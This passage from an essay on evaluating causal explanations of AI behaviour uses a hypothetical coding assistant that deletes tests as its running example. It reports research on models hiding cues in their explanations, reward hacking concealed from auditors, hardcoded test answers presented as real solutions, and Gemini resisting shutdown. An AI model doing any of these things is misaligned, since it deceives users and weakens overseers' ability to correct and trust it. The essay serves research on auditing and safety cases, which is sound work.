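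That percentage is not very reliable. When the same Claude model rated the claims again with a fixed set of instructions, it found a gap in 41.9% of them, and other models' figures ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. The ratings also depend a lot on how single words are classified. The rating guide puts "encodes" at the highest level, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a mere association. They also note that the study measures how readers might take the wording, not whether the findings are wrong.

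The coding company can apply the idea without settling such questions. Its logs can show that deletions are more common when the prompt contains "make all tests pass". A randomised experiment can show that removing this instruction reduces deletions on tasks like those tested. To conclude that the instruction caused Tuesday's deletion, the company also needs the assumptions that link a general effect to a single case.

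In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu propose that researchers publish the assumptions their causal claims depend on. Researchers would say whether a claim is causal, name the method that supports it, list the assumptions, test each main one in a way that could prove it wrong, and explain how the conclusion would change if one failed. In one case they discuss, researchers patched the direction in a model's activations that they expected to control a behaviour, and the behaviour changed as predicted. But patching a direction at right angles to it produced the same change, so the success of the first patch did not show that the model relied on the expected direction.

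The company's experiment depends on at least three assumptions: the assistant understands the task equally well without the sentence, the judge mislabels runs of both versions equally often, and the test tasks resemble customers' tasks. The engineers could check the second assumption by labelling a hundred runs of each version by hand.

None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu examined first had a section listing its assumptions. They report the same result for a larger set of 30, but the raters read only the abstracts and basic details of those papers, so they couldn't tell whether the full text had such a section. Lin and Liu also recognise that authors might copy a standard list without thinking. Requiring authors to test their assumptions makes this harder.

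### Saying in advance what would refute the account

If engineers try 20 useless edits and test each at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to work. They can then easily think of a reason why that edit was the right one. To prevent this, they can write down before testing which result would make them abandon their causal account.

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) applied this discipline to models' explanations of their own answers. He gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, adding the sentence increased how often they chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The cause was therefore known, but when asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases.

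A model might still use the expert's choice internally while writing an explanation that doesn't mention it. Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations that tracked which option the expert had named. In the most promising case, altering the activations along this direction changed the next-word probabilities in the explanation more than altering them along a comparable random direction did. Eftekharizadeh had also planned to run the whole procedure on scrambled labels, which produces a direction with no information about the expert's choice. That direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so the claim failed this test.

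Eftekharizadeh fixed the methods and the rules for judging them before analysing the final test data, and analysed those data only once. The fourth model did pass on one measure, but the edits compared were unequal in size. Eftekharizadeh reported both facts instead of changing the rule afterwards. A failure under these rules means only that the claim remains unproven, since the model might use the information in a way the experiment missed.

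In the case of the deleted tests, the engineers could predict that removing "make all tests pass" will cut deletions by at least four points more than removing an unrelated sentence of the same length. If removing the instruction cuts deletions by eight points and removing the unrelated sentence cuts them by six, only two points are due to the instruction's content. The account would then fail, even though the eight-point drop would have seemed to support it without the comparison.

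### Anecdotes and rival explanations

*Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Summerfield and colleagues think the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory. The paper warns that research on scheming could repeat these mistakes.

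A causal account should be tested against rival explanations, as the case of a chimpanzee called Nim shows. Nim seemed to sign in short sentences until Herbert Terrace, who had led the research, studied the video recordings. In 1979 he concluded that many of Nim's signs imitated or responded to what a teacher had just signed. The recordings could be used to decide between the two explanations because each predicted something different about who signed first.

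A chain of thought in which a model worries about its survival is a similar anecdote. Before researchers treat it as evidence of a motive, they need to know how often the model writes and acts this way when nothing threatens it. They also need an experiment in which such a motive would predict a different result from role-playing or confusion. Summerfield and colleagues are right that a striking transcript can't replace this work. A control matters less if the claim is only that a model can do something, because one genuine example refutes a developer's claim that it never does.

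### Investigations with a planted cause

Since nobody can look up the true cause of most model behaviour, researchers can't easily tell how often investigators identify it correctly. They can measure this by planting a cause in a model and asking investigators who don't know about it to explain the resulting behaviour.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only send it prompts failed. This suggests that access matters, but only one team lacked it, so that team's failure may have had as much to do with the team itself as with its limited access.

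*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated investigator on many more models. Each was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which gave 56 models in total. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses named the behaviour.

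The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised success to 58% by having another model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Tools that read or alter activations helped with some models but never matched the best prompting tools overall. Steering the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, which misled the investigator.

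The training method made as much difference as the tools. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest, which had been trained on example conversations and with a stricter form of training not to confess. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than conversation alone. A developer therefore learns very little when an audit like this finds nothing.

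One of the hidden behaviours resembles the coding company's problem. When a programming task was impossible, the model wrote code that returned the answers the tests expected and presented it as a complete solution. A tool that reads activations gave the investigator useful evidence, pointing towards programming competitions, but the investigator didn't form the right hypothesis from it. It kept asking general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for this behaviour.

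*AuditBench* measures whether an investigator can name a behaviour, but not whether it can explain what triggers it, so a correct guess is only the start of a causal account. Sheshadri and colleagues also acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning may leave clues that make the behaviour easier to find. The coding company could run a test closer to its own case, using its own engineers. One team would train a copy of the assistant to delete tests for a known reason and mix it with unaltered copies, and another team would investigate all the copies. The unaltered copies would show how often the investigators find a cause that isn't there.

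### Eight tests

These proposals, together with the failures described in earlier sections, suggest eight tests.

| Test | What the investigators should show | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Defined behaviour | A written rule for what counts, and how often the judge gets it wrong | Deciding afterwards what to count |
| Named intervention | The effect of changing one factor, with a margin of error | Crediting one change with the effect of another |
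| Prior prediction | The expected direction and rough size, written down before the runs | Keeping one lucky result out of twenty |
| Rivals excluded | An experiment for which the main rival predicts a different result | Accepting the first plausible story |
| Agreement between methods | The same answer from methods with different weaknesses | Repeating a shared error |
| Lasting fix | No return of the behaviour in new situations or after updates | Leaving a hidden trigger in place |
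| Stated scope | The models, versions and tasks that the evidence covers | Relying on the account where nobody has tested it |
| Outside replication | The same main result from people with no stake in it | Taking the developer's word |

An account that fails either of the first two tests is hardly a causal account, because nobody can tell what changed or what effect the change had. If only outside replication is missing, the account may be sound but is still provisional.

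Google DeepMind's account of the shutdown experiments is a good case for trying out the tests in the table, because another group studied the same problem. According to this account, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply because nothing in its instructions gave shutdown priority over the maths. The behaviour is clearly defined. The intervention is less well isolated, since the new instructions also explained the procedure. The team formed its hypothesis from the model's reasoning before testing it, but predicted only the direction of the effect, not its size.

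The evidence favours this account over the main alternative, that Gemini wants to keep running, because Gemini also complied when the request came after the maths, though it may still have a mild preference for continuing. The model's reasoning and the edits to the prompt support the same explanation, but they are not fully independent evidence, because the reasoning suggested which edits to try.

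In an outside replication, Palisade confirmed the effect of wording but could not eliminate resistance. The evidence for a lasting fix is even weaker, because DeepMind's runs cover one artificial setting and provide little evidence about later models or longer tasks. Someone who runs Gemini 2.5 Pro on similar work has good reason to state the priority explicitly, but the account doesn't justify claiming that models in general will let people switch them off.

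Updates are a particular problem for the last few tests. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can pass standard black-box tests, which examine only its answers, and still become severely misaligned after a single harmless update. A company should therefore repeat its main experiments after each change to the weights.

### No failures in 3,000 runs

It is hard to show that a fix has worked when the behaviour was already rare. The 3/n rule for a behaviour that never occurs in n runs shows why. If the assistant's true deletion rate is p, the probability of no deletions in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

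(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 runs without a deletion, the upper bound on the deletion rate is about 0.1%, which is compatible with about 1,000 deletions in a million similar tasks. The engineers would need about three million runs without a deletion to bring the bound down to one in a million. A single deletion in 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

Repeats of one task don't count as independent runs. If the engineers reach 3,000 runs by running 30 tasks 100 times each, and the task alone determines whether the assistant deletes anything, the bound is nearly 10%, the same as for 30 runs.

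A causal account can reduce the number of runs needed to bound the rate of a rare failure. Suppose the engineers' experiments indicate that the assistant deletes tests only when they contradict the customer's instructions, which happens in 1% of tasks. The engineers can write 3,000 such tasks. If they see no deletions, the upper bound on the deletion rate is 0.1% for those tasks and 0.001% for all tasks. They would need about 300,000 runs on ordinary tasks to reach the same bound.

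The saving depends on the account being right that deletions don't happen elsewhere. If the assistant also deletes tests in the other 99% of tasks, for a reason the engineers missed, the 3,000 special runs won't reveal it. The company should therefore use some of its runs on ordinary tasks, where a single deletion would refute the account.

### Stronger evidence for riskier decisions

Hill thought scientists should judge evidence on its merits, whatever decision depends on it. But he accepted that the evidence needed for action varies with how serious a mistake would be. He would have restricted a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence, and replaced a suspect industrial oil on fair evidence. He wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or a household fuel they liked.

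A simple formula captures the idea. Suppose acting on an account brings a benefit B if the account is right and a loss L if it is wrong, and q is the probability that it is right. Acting is worthwhile on average if

q > L / (B + L)

If the suspect sentence causes deletions, removing it might save the coding company €10,000 in complaints. If it doesn't, the company might lose €500 because its instructions are slightly less clear. The company should therefore remove the sentence even if the account has only a 5% chance of being right. Suppose the company has also kept test files read-only and wants to unlock them because it believes it has fixed the cause. If unlocking them is worth €10,000 in convenience and a mistake would cost €1 million, the account needs to be at least 99% likely to be right.

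The figures are invented, and nobody can measure q exactly, but the gap between 5% and 99% is large enough that rough guesses would still show it. In Hill's examples, people use a causal claim to justify a restriction, so acting on slight evidence is cautious. But AI developers often use one to justify lifting a restriction, arguing that they have found the cause of a problem and can now release the model, which makes acting on slight evidence dangerous.

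For Friday's prompt edit, the company could reasonably settle for a defined behaviour, a named intervention and a prediction made in advance. It should want the account to pass all eight tests before it unlocks the files. If a model might help someone attack a power grid, even passing all eight may not be enough, because the developer can't reproduce the conditions that matter most and has no mechanism to justify extrapolating to them.

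### The place of a causal account in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms must write one. A developer could use the same format to show what its decision depends on and which part would fail if a causal account turned out to be wrong.

The coding company's safety case might claim that customers will not permanently lose their tests. This could rest on three supporting claims.

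- The assistant rarely tries to delete tests, because the company has removed the cause.
- If it tries, the read-only setting stops it.
- If the setting fails, the customer can restore the files from a backup.

Only the first claim needs a causal account, which gives a reason to expect that the low rate in testing will continue in use. The read-only setting and the backup would work regardless of why the assistant made the attempt. But a reviewer should check whether one fault could defeat several protections. If the assistant can change file permissions and access the backups, a single unforeseen motive could lead it to defeat all three.

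The case should also list what would reopen it, such as a new model version or a deletion on a kind of task that is safe according to the account. Otherwise people may keep relying on the document long after its evidence has stopped applying.

Safety cases have often been unreliable when the people writing them already believed the conclusion. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that many of the people who worked on its safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. An AI developer with a release date could make a similar mistake by treating months without an incident as proof that it had found the cause.

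The coding company could guard against this by giving its saved records to reviewers who have no stake in the release and paying them to find tasks on which the causal account fails. If they find such a task, the company should narrow the account's scope and leave the test files read-only.
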